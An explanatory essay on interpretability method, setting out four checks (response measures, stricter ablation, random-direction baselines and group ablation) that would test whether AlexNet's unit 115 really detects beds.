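Unit 115 is the bed unit that Zhou and colleagues removed from AlexNet. They illustrate what it responds to with the nine images that activate it most, which show beds. Four further checks would make the claim that unit 115 detects beds much stronger.

The first is another measure of the response, because top images alone can't rule out a broader description such as "bedding" or "soft furniture". It would help to measure the unit's overlap with labelled beds and to test it on photographs that separate the possibilities, such as sofas with blankets, bare mattresses and beds outdoors. A unit with a good score can still respond mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues report that an airplane unit in another network separates ImageNet's two airplane classes from the rest with 85.6% accuracy when both groups are weighted equally. If its error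 rate is the same for both groups, only about one in 85 of the images above its threshold shows an airplane.

Unit 115 has clearly passed one check, class-level ablation, since removing it reduced accuracy most on youth hostels and bedrooms. A stricter version would name the classes in advance, use new photographs, and separate bedroom photographs with a visible bed from those without one. If removing the unit lowered accuracy equally on both, the unit would be contributing something about bedrooms other than the bed.

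A random-direction baseline shows whether removing almost anything from the layer would do similar damage. Zhou and colleagues' comparison covers the whole layer, not unit 115 in particular. To test unit 115, a researcher could remove many random directions one at a time and measure the damage to the classification of youth hostels and bedrooms. The changes should be equally large. The speckle researchers ensured this in their own comparisons by scaling the larger change down to match the smaller. A harder test would find the weighted sum of units that best predicts beds in one set of images, then remove that direction on another set. If this did far more damage than removing unit 115, the unit would hold only part of the layer's information about beds.

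Group ablation tests for the same thing without fitting a direction. The researcher would remove unit 115 together with the other units that respond to beds, and compare the result with removing an equally active group that doesn't. Zhou and colleagues' greedy removals don't test this, because they chose units by how much damage removing them caused, not by what the units responded to. If removing the whole bed group ruined bedroom recognition, unit 115 would be one of several bed detectors. If also removing the other units did no further damage, the network would be relying mainly on unit 115 for its information about beds.

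If a unit passed all four checks, researchers could justifiably say that it responds to beds and that this network uses it to recognize certain scenes. That still wouldn't explain how the network recognizes bedrooms, which also depends on other units and on how later layers combine them. An explanation should let someone predict new cases, such as whether the network will mistake a hospital ward for a bedroom, or how it will classify a photograph of an empty room if unit 115 is switched on.
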